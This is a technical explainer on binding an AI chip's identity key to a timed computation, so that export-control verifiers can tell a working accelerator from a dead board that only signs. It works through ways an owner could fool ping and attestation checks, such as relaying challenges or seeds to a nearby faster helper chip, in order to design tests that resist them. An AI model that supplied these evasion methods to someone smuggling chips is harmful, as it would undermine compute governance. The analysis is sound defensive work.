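# Binding a Chip's Identity Key to a Performance Test So That the Work Cannot Be Done Elsewhere

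## Why a signature on the finished result is not enough

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications on which neural networks run. Many recent accelerators carry an identity key, a secret number that the manufacturer places in only one chip so that the chip can prove its identity. A government that restricts exports of accelerators, or a customer who rents one in a distant data centre, may want to know both that they are communicating with a particular chip and that it still does an accelerator's work. Each check is fairly easy alone, but combining them is hard because one machine can hold the key while another does the computing.

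### Keys, challenges and attestation

A chip's identity key has two halves, one secret and one public. The chip keeps the secret half and signs a message by combining the two into a short string, the signature, that nobody without the secret half could have produced. Anyone can check the signature against the public half. The manufacturer issues a certificate, which is its own signed statement that the public half belongs to a genuine chip.

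Someone who copied yesterday's signed message could send it again today, so a signature alone doesn't prove that the key was used recently. To rule out such a replay, the verifier (the party that wants the proof) first sends a challenge, which is a fresh random value too long to guess. If a valid signature on that value comes back, the verifier knows that somebody used the key after the challenge was sent.

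Remote attestation builds on this exchange. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as a way for a device to prove to a distant party that it is in a certain state, such as running particular software, without revealing more than it must. The paper gives the example of a mobile phone, which sends the network a unique number that the operator checks against a list of stolen handsets. A phone's number is weaker than a key because anyone who learns the number can repeat it, whereas a chip can sign repeatedly without revealing its key. On an accelerator, the security processor, a small separate core, guards the identity key and signs reports about the chip.

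### What a ping measures

Timing a challenge and response turns it into a location check. A server at a known place, called a "landmark", sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a quick reply rules out a distant chip because nothing travels faster than light.

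Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a message takes T milliseconds one way, the chip is at most D = 200 × T kilometres from the server. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore receives its signed reply after 6 milliseconds. Half of that is 3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

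A ping time gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance, because congestion, the time the chip spends signing and indirect routes all make it look farther away than it is. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. An unsigned proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would therefore have each landmark ping the chip about twenty times and keep the fastest reply, then combine the distances from several landmarks. A cautious verifier could convert ping times to distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no private cable or radio link can beat. However, IAPS's experiments with real ping times suggested that honest chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

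GPS would be more precise, but its signals seldom get through a data centre's walls, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device for about $200 that fakes them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes a demonstration of ping checks on Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism that can show whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. In the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, pings are one of about four options, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had privately assured him the company could track its chips, according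 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and the text was due within days, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The most thorough public assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged pings backed by physical inspections the most robust and feasible method, though with "significant shortcomings".

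### A dead board that still signs

A ping locates the key, and it locates the accelerator only if the two are together, which they usually are. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), that Nvidia's secret key is on the die, very small and difficult to remove. Someone with physical access might still extract it, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and could then answer pings from anywhere. Even if the key stays on the die, a chip can keep signing after it is no longer useful as an accelerator.

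Suppose an owner in an approved country has two accelerators, one working and one whose memory has failed but whose security processor still runs. The owner sells the working one to a forbidden buyer, reports it as scrapped, and leaves the broken one plugged in. The broken one still answers every ping promptly and from the right place. The registry therefore shows one chip scrapped and one in service at home, although the chip listed as scrapped is running abroad and the one at home can't do any work.

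A regulator who relied on pings and paperwork would miss a scrapped board that can still sign, though one who insisted on collecting every scrapped board would catch it. The same is true of a board that someone has deliberately stripped of its valuable memory, leaving the part that signs. The trick would be easier still if the maker put the security processor on a separate piece of silicon from the arithmetic units, because someone could then remove the arithmetic units and leave the chip's identity behind. Nobody seems to know how often any of this happens, but there is enough money at stake to fund such tricks. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

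Dead boards that still respond to location checks hinder the search for smugglers and also distort estimates of model size. IAPS suggests that regulators could use verified locations to find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the models their owners might be training. These estimates assume that every chip that responds can also compute.

### The naive protocol, message by message

The natural remedy is to require the chip to do a heavy computation before it signs. Let c be the challenge, F that computation, which is publicly known, and R its result. F might use c as the seed to fill tens of gigabytes of memory with pseudo-random numbers, multiply them together as matrices, and reduce the product to a 32-byte digest, a fingerprint that changes completely if any input changes. Suppose a healthy accelerator needs ten seconds for this and less powerful machines need far longer.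 The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks c at random, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip computes R = F(c), which takes about ten seconds.
3. The security processor signs c and R together with the identity key, and the chip returns R and the signature.
4. The verifier stops the clock. It checks the signature against the chip's public key, compares R with a run of F on an accelerator of its own, and confirms that the clock shows little more than ten seconds.

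Because c is fresh, nobody could have prepared R in advance. A slow machine would miss the deadline, and a chip with a different key could not produce the signature. The signature covers both c and R, so nobody on the network can substitute another result.

Suppose the dead board takes the chip's place. It is the key holder, the device that contains the identity key, whether or not it can still compute. The owner also has a helper, another machine that does the computation for the key holder. The helper can be the accelerator that went abroad or one that the owner rents by the hour. Together they answer as follows.

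1. The challenge c arrives at the computer that hosts the key holder. The host forwards it to the helper.
2. The helper computes R = F(c) in the usual ten seconds. It needs no key for this, because F and c are the only ingredients.
3. The helper sends the 32 bytes of R back to the host.
4. The host passes R to the key holder, whose security processor signs c and R in a fraction of a second. The host returns R and the signature to the verifier.

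Every check works as designed and passes. R is correct, the signature is genuine, and the measured time is ten seconds plus one round trip to the helper, which adds only a few tenths of a second even if the helper is on the other side of the world. This arrangement is the split, and the naive protocol has no defence against it.

A signature scheme guarantees that nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message, but it does not guarantee where the message came from. A signature on c and R therefore proves that the key holder had R, not that the chip computed it. Adding words such as "computed on this chip" to the signed message would not help, because the security processor would sign the same words over a result computed elsewhere.

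The verifier also cannot detect the split from the messages, because an honest run and a split run produce the same c, the same R and an equally valid signature. Only the timing differs, and in the naive protocol the difference is too small to notice.

Existing precautions protect the key, but they do not prevent this attack. Most accelerators cannot communicate with a landmark directly, so an ordinary processor, the CPU, does it for them, and the unsigned proposal requires the CPU to relay only messages that the accelerator has signed. According to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the tracking plans, CSET recommends placing the signing in firmware as a compromise between software, which is cheap but insecure, and new hardware, which would come too late for chips already sold. An owner who splits the signing from the computation can comply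 with all of this, because the key is never copied, the CPU forges nothing, and the firmware is unmodified.

Running a ping check alongside the performance test does not help either. The ping shows that the key is in Kuala Lumpur, and the test shows that some accelerator spent ten seconds on F, but both are true even when a helper in Shenzhen runs the test for the key holder.

Splitting the signing from the computing is also cheap. IAPS sorts cheats by their resources and by how much they mind discovery, and describes a middle group, the "covertly adversarial", who will spend real money but want to avoid getting caught. The split is close to ideal for such an owner because it needs no laboratory and leaves no mark on the board. A single working accelerator could do the computing for 8,640 boards if each faced one ten-second test a day, at evenly spaced times. Challenging all the boards at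 the same moment would make the fraud much more expensive, because the owner would need one working accelerator per board, but it would still not show that any of the boards can compute.

### Handing over a secret seed

If the flaw is that the key is used too late, one might use it at the start. The chip first signs c and uses the signature, s, as the seed of the computation, so that R = F(s). It returns s and R. The verifier checks that s is a valid signature on c, then computes F(s) itself and compares the result with R. Nobody, including the helper, can begin the computation with c alone, because it requires s, which only the identity key can produce.

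That stops an outsider who intercepts the challenge, but not the owner. The key holder produces s almost at once, and the host forwards s to the helper instead of c. The message is about a hundred bytes long. The helper can compute F(s) as easily as F(c) and returns the result as before, so the delay is again a single round trip.

On an ordinary machine, the owner can read the seed s. The arithmetic units need s before they can start, so it has to leave the security processor and pass through software and memory that the owner controls. A chip might instead give s only to a protected program that the owner cannot read, but that is a different design, and the test would then depend on that protection holding.

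Similar repairs fail for the same reason. Suppose the chip signs c to get the seed and also signs R at the end. The host sends the seed to the helper, the helper returns R for the second signature, and the split needs no more messages than before. If the chip instead uses a public algorithm to expand its secret seed into gigabytes of key-dependent data, the helper still doesn't need a huge download, because the host can send the short seed and the helper can expand it. Each of these designs makes the work wait for the key only once or twice in ten seconds, and a helper can still finish in time with so few waits.

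A good test must show three things. The first is which key answered, which a signature on a fresh challenge proves. The second is that enough computation took place before the deadline, which a correct R shows if F is hard enough. The third is that the key and the computation cannot be separated, meaning that an owner who puts them in different machines must either miss the deadline or return a wrong result. The naive protocol and the secret seed both meet the first two conditions but not the third. To meet it, the computation must use the key so often, at times and with inputs that nobody can predict, that a helper at the far end of a cable spends more time waiting than computing.

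## How much delay a split adds

To defeat a split, every design that binds the key to the computation must satisfy one inequality. The inequality determines how often the computation must wait for the key, based on the helper's speed, its distance from the key holder and the precision of the verifier's timing.

### The inequality

Suppose the challenge starts a chain of steps, each a block of computation followed by one key operation (a single use of the identity key). The key operation takes the block's result as input, and the next block needs the key operation's output, so nobody can reorder the steps or run them in parallel. Only the key holder can perform key operations, so a helper that does the computing has to send a message to the key holder and wait for the reply at every step.

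These quantities decide whether the split is fast enough:

- N is the number of steps in the chain.
- t is the time the genuine accelerator needs to compute one block.
- s is the time one key operation takes.
- a is the helper's speed relative to the genuine accelerator. An identical chip has a = 1, and a chip that finishes a block in half the time has a = 2.
- r is the round trip between the key holder and the helper, the time a very short message takes to go there and come back.
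- m is the extra time it takes to push one step's data through the link. It is almost zero if only a 32-byte digest has to cross, and large if gigabytes do.
- D is the tolerance, the total extra time the verifier allows before rejecting the answer. (In the ping formula, D stood for a distance.)

An honest chip computes a block and uses its key N times over, so it needs

N(t + s).

In a split, the helper finishes each block in t/a, but every step also costs a round trip and a transfer. The key operation takes as long as before because it still runs on the key holder. The split therefore needs

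N(t/a + s + r + m).

The verifier rejects any answer that takes longer than N(t + s) + D. Setting the split time above that limit, dividing by N and cancelling s, which appears on both sides, gives the condition for catching the split:

r + m > t(1 − 1/a) + D/N.

The left side is the time the split loses at each step. On the right, t(1 − 1/a) is the time it saves at each step because the helper is faster, and D/N is each step's share of the tolerance. A longer chain shrinks D/N but leaves t(1 − 1/a) unchanged, because each added step brings another saving from the helper as well as another round trip.

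A helper can save at most t. A verifier who doesn't know what machines the owner has can therefore assume an infinitely fast helper and require r + m > t + D/N. If little data crosses the link, each block must then take less time than the round trip.

### Three helpers at three distances

An example chain has 1,000 steps, with t = 1 ms and s = 0.1 ms. Only a digest crosses the link, so m is negligible, and for now the tolerance D is zero. The honest time is 1,000 × 1.1 ms, or 1.1 seconds.

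At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the two devices. The table gives the total time for a split with a helper of the same speed and with one twice as fast.

| Helper's distance from the key holder | Round trip | Split time, same speed | Split time, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 km (roughly Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen) | 25 ms | 26.1 s | 25.6 s |
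| 100 km | 1 ms | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 5 km | 0.05 ms | 1.15 s | 0.65 s |

The verifier easily catches an accelerator moved to Shenzhen that computes for a dead board in Kuala Lumpur. It also catches a fast helper 100 km away, which answers half a second late. But a helper 5 km away that is twice as fast answers almost half a second earlier than an honest chip would.

A nearby helper that adds 0.05 ms of delay breaks even when it saves 0.05 ms on each 1 ms block, which requires a = 1/0.95, or only about 5% more speed. A well-cooled, overclocked chip of the same model might manage that, and a newer model would do so easily. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia's newest GPU generation, Rubin, has 3.5 times the training compute and 5 times the inference compute of the previous generation, Blackwell. An owner whose key holder is a dead Blackwell board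 could use a Rubin as the helper.

Shorter blocks leave the helper less time to save. If t = 0.1 ms, a helper with a = 2 saves only 0.05 ms per step, but that still covers a round trip of 0.05 ms, so the helper can be up to about 5 km away, such as in a data centre across town, and still meet the deadline. To exclude the same helper at 1 km, the verifier would need blocks shorter than 0.02 ms.

### The cost of a tolerance

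Real tests cannot run with D = 0, and the effect of the tolerance depends on where it comes from. Some delays occur once per test, such as the trip between the verifier and the chip. If the verifier allows 50 ms for those, a split can add 0.05 ms per step to a chain of 1,000 steps, enough for another 5 km of fibre. With 10,000 steps, it can add only a tenth of that per step.

Other delays grow with the length of the test. If honest chips vary in speed by 2% because some run hotter than others, the verifier has to allow 2% of 1.1 ms, or 0.022 ms, at every step. This would let the owner split the work across a distance of about 2 km, and making the chain longer does not remove that allowance.

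Tests of this type have been used longest in software attestation, which checks a device by timing a checksum that the device computes over its own memory. The split is an old problem there. *Attestation Waves* (2021) calls it a "proxy attack", in which a device forwards its challenge to another device, which computes the checksum and returns it in time. According to a literature review, *Remote Attestation* (2021), software attestation assumes that devices don't collude, and its timing checks become unreliable when the device is more than one network hop from the verifier.

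One remedy is to time the answer closer to the device. *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (Schulz, Wachsmann and Sadeghi, 2011) proposes that a direct neighbour of the device do the timing and send the verifier an authenticated measurement. This removes most of the network's share of D, but it only works if the neighbour is trustworthy. In a data centre that belongs to the suspect, someone else would have to install and guard the timing device.

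The type of computation affects the tolerance too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several puzzles on Nvidia GPUs. One was a proof of work, a random search for an input whose hash falls below a target. Its solution times followed an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, so one slow answer is very weak evidence of a split. Times varied much less for a puzzle made of squarings that must be done in sequence, so a verifier could set a much smaller D for it.

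### Round trips today

For a distant helper, r is so large that almost any chain is enough. Microsoft's published median round trips between its cloud regions, for the month to 29 June 2025, ranged from 3 ms between two neighbouring Australian regions to 393 ms between New Zealand and South Africa. The median was 7 ms between its two British regions and about 85 ms between the eastern United States and the Netherlands. Verizon measured an average round trip of 70.4 ms across the Atlantic in October 2026. New York and London are about 5,570 km apart, so light in a straight fibre would need 56 ms for the round trip, and an owner with a better cable could get closer to that. A verifier should therefore calculate r from the distance and use published averages only as a guide to ordinary networks.

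Delays are a hundred or more times shorter inside a data centre. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) reports that, on servers with Nvidia's B200 GPUs, a GPU took 17.9 microseconds (µs) to fetch 512 bytes from a GPU in another server. Within a rack, Nvidia's NVLink cables connect GPUs directly. In *Every Microsecond Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) sent a single value back and forth between two GPUs over NVLink, and their figures give a round trip of about 2.2 µs.

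The table shows how short a block must be to catch a helper in each place, with no tolerance and negligible data.

| Where the helper is | Round trip | Longest block, helper twice as fast | Longest block, helper 3.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 2.2 µs | 4.4 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Another server in the same data centre | 18 µs | 36 µs | 25 µs |
| Neighbouring cloud region | 3 ms | 6 ms | 4.2 ms |
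| Other side of the Atlantic | 70 ms | 141 ms | 99 ms |

The short distances are best cases for the owner, since a dead board whose host computer relays the messages would reply more slowly than a healthy GPU. Even so, catching a helper in the same rack by delay alone looks nearly hopeless. Shen and colleagues measured 0.306 µs for a round trip from a GPU's processors to its shared cache. A block of 3.1 µs has time for about ten such trips in sequence, which is too few to meaningfully test an accelerator with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

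### Depth counts, width does not

N in the inequality is the number of key operations that must run one after another, not the total number. Suppose a test contains 1,000 key operations and a round trip between the helper and the key holder takes 1 ms. If the operations form one chain, the split adds 1,000 round trips, or one second. If they form 100 independent chains of ten steps each, the helper can advance all the chains together, sending 100 requests in one message and receiving 100 replies in the next. The split then adds only ten round trips, or 10 ms. The key holder does the same amount of work in both cases, but the split adds 99% less delay in the second test and is therefore much harder to detect.

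Miller, Juels and colleagues faced the same problem in *Permacoin*, a design for a version of Bitcoin in which participants earn coins by storing data. Each guess at a solution requires fetching blocks of data in an unpredictable order, so a participant who keeps the data on a remote server waits for one round trip per block, which adds up to several minutes in their example of 6,000 fetches. But they note that if each guess takes little enough time, the participant can work on several at once and overlap the fetches.

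A performance test needs some parallel work, because an accelerator is fast only when thousands of its arithmetic lanes are busy. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 of their sequential puzzles side by side for this reason. The parallel work is better done inside each step. A large matrix multiplication can occupy the whole chip, and a single key operation on the digest of its result can then unlock the next multiplication.

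Depth also disappears if the helper can make its requests early. If the key operation's input can take only a few values, the helper can request all the answers in one batch and never wait again. Schulz and colleagues consider such an attack on a version of their scheme with 20-bit inputs. Their hardware answers 14,000 requests a second, so a batch of all the roughly one million possible inputs would take 75 seconds, while an honest run takes under three. The attack is too slow here because the hardware is slow. If each key operation took one microsecond, the batch would take about a second.

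Short replies from the key cause a similar problem. If the reply were a single bit, an owner with two helpers could start the next block for both possible values while the reply was in transit, then discard the wrong result, so the wait would overlap with useful work. Each extra bit doubles the number of helpers needed, so replies of 32 bits or more rule this out.

### Slow key operations and interleaved chains

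A slow key operation weakens the test even though s cancels out of the inequality. The main problem is that the measured time then depends mostly on the key operation instead of the accelerator. Suppose t = 0.1 ms and s = 1 ms. An honest step takes 1.1 ms, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of it. An accelerator that has lost half its speed needs 1.2 ms per step, only 9% more, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance would pass it.

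A slow key operation also gives the owner something to speed up. The inequality assumes that the key operation takes as long in a split as in an honest run. If honest software reaches the key through a slow driver, and the owner writes a faster one that cuts the time from s to s′, the saving of s − s′ is added to the helper's advantages on the right-hand side. Cutting 5% from a 1 ms key operation saves 0.05 ms per step, as much as a helper with a = 2 saves on a 0.1 ms block.

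Interleaving is the usual way to hide a slow operation. The accelerator works on c chains in turn. It computes a block of the first chain, sends the result to the key unit, and starts on the second chain without waiting for the reply. If (c − 1)t is at least s, the first reply is ready by the time the accelerator returns to the first chain. Each round then takes ct, the arithmetic units stay busy, and the test again measures the accelerator's speed.

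In a split, each chain can advance only once in t/a + s + r + m. The verifier will notice only if this is longer than an honest round, so the condition becomes

r + m > ct − t/a − s,

plus the tolerance. The right side is the delay that the owner can afford at each step. With t = 0.1 ms, s = 1 ms and a = 2, the accelerator needs 11 chains to stay busy, and the allowance is 1.1 − 0.05 − 1 = 0.05 ms. That equals the allowance for a single chain, so interleaving exactly enough chains costs the verifier nothing. Each surplus chain adds another 0.1 ms, or 10 km of fibre. With 20 chains the allowance is 0.95 ms, and a helper 95 km away passes.

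This works only if the key unit can handle many operations at once. A unit that handles them one at a time needs 11 ms for the 11 key operations in each round, while the arithmetic takes 1.1 ms, so the accelerator is again idle most of the time.

Schulz and colleagues suggest a different remedy. Their key operation is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose answers depend on manufacturing variation and so differ from chip to chip. The checksum needs about 14,000 answers a second, but they expect a PUF to give only about 200 a second. They would have two PUFs take turns seeding a much faster keyed function, and each seed would last 35 steps, or about 2.5 ms. The fast function has to be in protected hardware, because if the owner could read a seed, the helper could run the function itself and would wait for the key holder only once every 35 steps.

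### Binding by data volume

All the designs so far rely on r and keep m close to zero. A design can instead rely on m, making each step move more data between the computation and the key than any outside link can carry in time. This is possible because a chip reads its own memory much faster than it can exchange data with other machines.

According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). The GPU's NVLink connection carries 3 TB/s and its share of the ordinary network 0.45 TB/s, counting both directions. *LCMP* (2026) puts the capacity of links between data centres at tens to hundreds of gigabits per second (Gb/s), and 400 Gb/s is 0.05 TB/s. The table shows how long one pass over the whole memory would take if all the data had to cross each link and the owner could use the full two-way capacity in one direction, which is a generous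 assumption.

| Route | Speed | Time for 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own memory | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
| NVLink, within the rack | 3 TB/s | 96 ms |
| Network, to another rack | 0.45 TB/s | 0.64 s |
| A 400 Gb/s line to another data centre | 0.05 TB/s | 5.8 s |

The helper in the same rack, whose 2.2 µs delay was almost impossible to detect, is now more than six times too slow. Its computing speed doesn't matter, because it spends its time waiting for data. Depth matters less too, since one large transfer takes as long as many small ones.

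Long lines also tend to deliver less than their nominal speed. According to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026), a single ordinary internet connection with a 56 ms round trip that loses one packet in 100,000 carries only about 0.5 Gb/s. At that rate, 288 GB would take over an hour. The owner can open more connections, but filling a 400 Gb/s line takes about 256 of them, even if only one packet in a million is lost. The verifier should assume that the owner has opened enough connections to fill the line.

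Because data can arrive while the helper is computing, the transfer time may overlap with other work. The cautious test therefore requires m alone to exceed the whole honest step, that is, m > t + s + D/N. The example from Schulz and colleagues meets this stricter condition. Their device, a small sensor node, takes 2.87 seconds to run 40,000 steps. A helper would have to exchange 180 bits with it at each step, or about 7 million bits in all. The node's radio and cable together carry 365 kilobits per second, so the transfers would take 19.26 seconds even with an infinitely fast helper and no round-trip delay.

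Monfared and colleagues tested whether 60 GB of random data was in the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU or in the slower main memory of its host computer. Over 550 runs, the response times differed by more than 350 ms, thousands of times longer than the round trip to a helper 5 km away. They didn't work out how often the test would give false alarms or miss a violation, and the test doesn't involve an identity key. A second GPU of the same model could hold a copy of the data and pass in the first one's place. They call this "acceptable under our threat model", but it would not be acceptable in a test meant to catch a split.

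Their result shows that in a volume test, the key unit itself must also take in or produce the bulk data, and the data must be new for each challenge. The m in the inequality counts only the bytes that must cross the link, not all the bytes that the computation uses. If the owner can copy the data to the helper in advance, m is zero. It is also close to zero if the data is generated from a short seed that the owner can read, or if the key signs only a digest of the data.

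The owner can't easily buy a way around the limit, because every byte has to pass through the key holder's own ports, which don't change after the board leaves the factory. Links are getting faster. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack, built from GPUs one generation older than Rubin, with NVLink connections of 1.8 TB/s per GPU. But a helper with faster links doesn't increase the capacity of the key holder's ports. A verifier who knows the key holder's model can add up that capacity and set the data volume accordingly.

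However, the demand on the key unit is severe because it has to take in data faster than the outside links can deliver it. On a Rubin GPU, that means more than 3 TB/s. If the unit were slower, it would limit the speed of the honest run, and a helper in the same rack could then keep it supplied without falling behind.

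## Letting the key choose the next memory address

One way to make a computation wait for the key at every step is to let the key decide which part of the chip's memory the computation reads next. Researchers arrived at this design by repairing the timed checksum of software attestation. (A checksum is a short number calculated from data, which almost always changes when the data change.)

### The timed checksum

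Software attestation checks for malicious code on a device that has no security hardware. Arvind Seshadri and three colleagues published SWATT, a version for small embedded devices, in 2004. The following year, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues applied the idea to an ordinary server processor, Intel's Pentium IV Xeon, in *Pioneer*.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge and starts a clock. The challenge sets the starting value of the checksum and of a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns one number into a long, irregular-looking sequence.
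2. On each pass through a loop, the generator produces a memory address. The device reads the word stored there and mixes it into the checksum.
3. After enough passes to have read every word at least once, with high probability, the device returns the checksum.
4. The verifier, which knows what the memory should contain, computes the same checksum. It accepts the device if the two match and the answer came in time.

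Malware that has overwritten part of the memory can keep a clean copy of the original words elsewhere and read from that instead. Because it can't tell in advance which pass will touch an altered word, it has to check every read, which slows down every pass. The mixing step alternates addition with XOR, a bitwise operation, because changing their order changes the result. An attacker therefore can't save time by rearranging the work or sharing it among processors.

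In Pioneer, the fastest attack that Seshadri and colleagues identified adds only 0.6 of a clock cycle per pass on a 2.8 GHz processor. The attacker might also save up to 0.25 ms per test by using a faster network path and loading the processor's caches early, so the test needs about 1.2 million passes before the added delay exceeds the time saved. They used 2.5 million passes, which took about 49 ms, and the attack added about half a millisecond. In two-hour trials at two places on their local network, the altered code missed the deadline every time, even when they didn't count its network delay. At one of the two places, 5 of 60 honest runs also missed the deadline.

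### Why nobody else could be allowed to help

A test that depends on a difference of about 1% fails if the attacker's processor is slightly faster than expected. Seshadri and colleagues therefore assume that the verifier knows the processor's model, clock speed and memory latency, and that nobody has overclocked it. They also assume that the device can't contact any other machine while the test runs, since a faster machine could compute the checksum for it. To guarantee this, they suggest connecting the device to the verifier with a dedicated cable, or configuring the network switches so that the device's packets reach only the verifier.

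These assumptions limit the test to places where the verifier controls the wiring. The test is no use against an owner who wants to pass off a dead board as a working accelerator, because that owner controls the building, the network and the hardware. A helper only 2% faster than the tested processor would save about 1 ms on Pioneer's 49 ms run. That is enough time for a round trip to a helper almost 100 km away, and the helper needs only one, to receive the challenge and return the checksum.

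The checksum doesn't identify the device either. It contains nothing secret, so every processor of the same model with the same memory contents gives the same answer. Other researchers had tried to tie the checksum to the hardware by mixing in side effects such as cache behaviour, but Schulz and colleagues point out that these are common to all devices of a type, so they can't distinguish one unit from another.

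### Putting the key into the loop

Schulz and colleagues keep the timed checksum and add a function that only one device can compute. In their main design this is a PUF, the circuit whose answers depend on manufacturing variation. Write M[p] for the memory block at address p, x for the generator's state, z for the running checksum and y for the output of the device's own function. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the device sets x₀ to c and derives the starting values z₀ and y₀ from it. In each step i, from 1 to k, the device then computes:

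- (pᵢ, xᵢ) = Next(xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁). The generator produces a new address and a new state from its old state and the last output of the device's function.
- yᵢ = Key(zᵢ₋₁). The device's function takes the previous checksum as its input.
- zᵢ = Mix(zᵢ₋₁, M[pᵢ]). The addressed memory block enters the checksum.

After k steps the device returns zₖ, and the verifier checks its value and the time it took.

The checksum and the device's function now depend on each other. The function's outputs determine which blocks to read, so nobody can compute the checksum ahead of the function. Collecting the outputs in advance is also impossible, because each one requires a checksum value that exists only after the earlier blocks have been read and mixed. A helper that does the reading and mixing must therefore keep querying the key holder, and each query adds the delay described in the previous section.

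The delay a helper accumulates depends on which step's address yᵢ determines. In the loop above, yᵢ determines the address for step i + 1, so the device can compute yᵢ and zᵢ at the same time. A helper can overlap them too, by sending zᵢ₋₁ to the key holder and computing zᵢ while the message is travelling, so each round trip covers two steps. In the paper's example of 40,000 steps, a helper with a 1 ms round trip would lose about 20 seconds, compared with 2.87 seconds for the whole honest run. An earlier and shorter paper by Schulz and colleagues used yᵢ to choose the address in step i. A helper then needs a round trip at every step, but the honest device must also wait for its own key before each read.

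The 40,000 steps come from SCUBA, an existing attestation scheme for wireless sensor nodes. SCUBA's generator holds a 16-bit number x and replaces it at each step with x + (x² OR 5). To add the key, Schulz and colleagues XOR y into that formula and leave the rest unchanged. The 160-bit checksum has ten 16-bit parts, and each step updates one part with the memory word, its address, the step number, the processor's status flags and the two preceding parts. To prevent guessing, they require the device's function to output at least 80 bits in total over the run, so even one bit per step is more than enough.

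### What the loop takes for granted

The scheme allows for an attacker who can install any software on the device, knows every algorithm, and can read, change or reroute all messages between the device and the verifier. But it relies on several assumptions about the hardware.

- The device's outside connections must be much slower than the internal path between its processor and the PUF. This holds for a sensor node with a radio. It is less safe for an accelerator with NVLink connections to its neighbours.
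- The PUF must be tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open the device and reach the circuit changes its answers permanently. Nobody can then tap the wires between the processor, the memory and the PUF, copy the PUF or make it run faster.
- Someone must enrol the device in a secure place before its owner receives it.
- The verifier must know the device's exact hardware and software, and must be able to emulate its computation fast enough.

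The loop doesn't need a PUF. Schulz and colleagues say in a footnote that a simpler version could use an HMAC with a hard-wired key. An HMAC is a message authentication code that only someone with the key can compute. They chose a PUF for tamper evidence, which an ordinary stored key does not provide. The HMAC version is more natural for accelerators because the manufacturer already places a secret key in each chip. The loop then binds the computation to the key, and protecting the key is a separate problem.

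### Checking an answer that depends on a secret

In an ordinary timed checksum, the verifier can recompute the answer because it has all the information the device has. Here the answer depends on a function that only the device can compute, so the verifier can't recompute it in the same way. If outsiders could compute the function, a helper could too. Schulz and colleagues describe three solutions to this problem.

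The verifier can hold a model of the function. If the function is a PUF that measures tiny delays along circuit paths, the manufacturer can build an accurate mathematical model of it while a special interface is open, then permanently disable the interface and give the model to the verifier. The verifier can then check any number of tests, even after software updates. But the model can compute everything the chip's function can, so a helper with a stolen copy could do the work without the chip. Schulz and colleagues also warned that the security of such PUFs needed more study, and attackers may be able to learn the model without stealing it.

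To check an answer computed with an HMAC, the verifier needs the key itself. A manufacturer that kept copies of all its chips' keys could check every answer, but it might not want to trust foreign governments or cloud customers with the copies. The chip could instead combine its identity key with the challenge to make a one-time key, and use only that key in the loop. The manufacturer could give the verifier this one-time key, which is useless for any other challenge. The key must stay secret until the deadline, but afterwards the verifier could publish it so that anyone could repeat the calculation. The chip would have to keep the one-time key inside its key unit, because otherwise the owner could pass it to a helper.

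Alternatively, the verifier can run the whole test on the device many times before it leaves the factory and record each challenge with its answer. Later, the verifier sends one of these challenges and compares the device's answer with the recorded one. This is the easiest check, but each challenge works only once, so the length of the list limits how many times anyone can test the device. One ten-second test a day for five years requires 1,825 recorded runs. The list would fit in roughly 100 kilobytes, but making it would occupy the chip for about five hours at the factory. Someone who stole the list could answer without the chip.

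Schulz and colleagues add that stored runs prevent software updates, because the checksum covers the software. This is a serious defect in a malware test, but a performance test could avoid it by filling memory with numbers generated from the challenge. Those numbers stay the same whatever software the owner installs.

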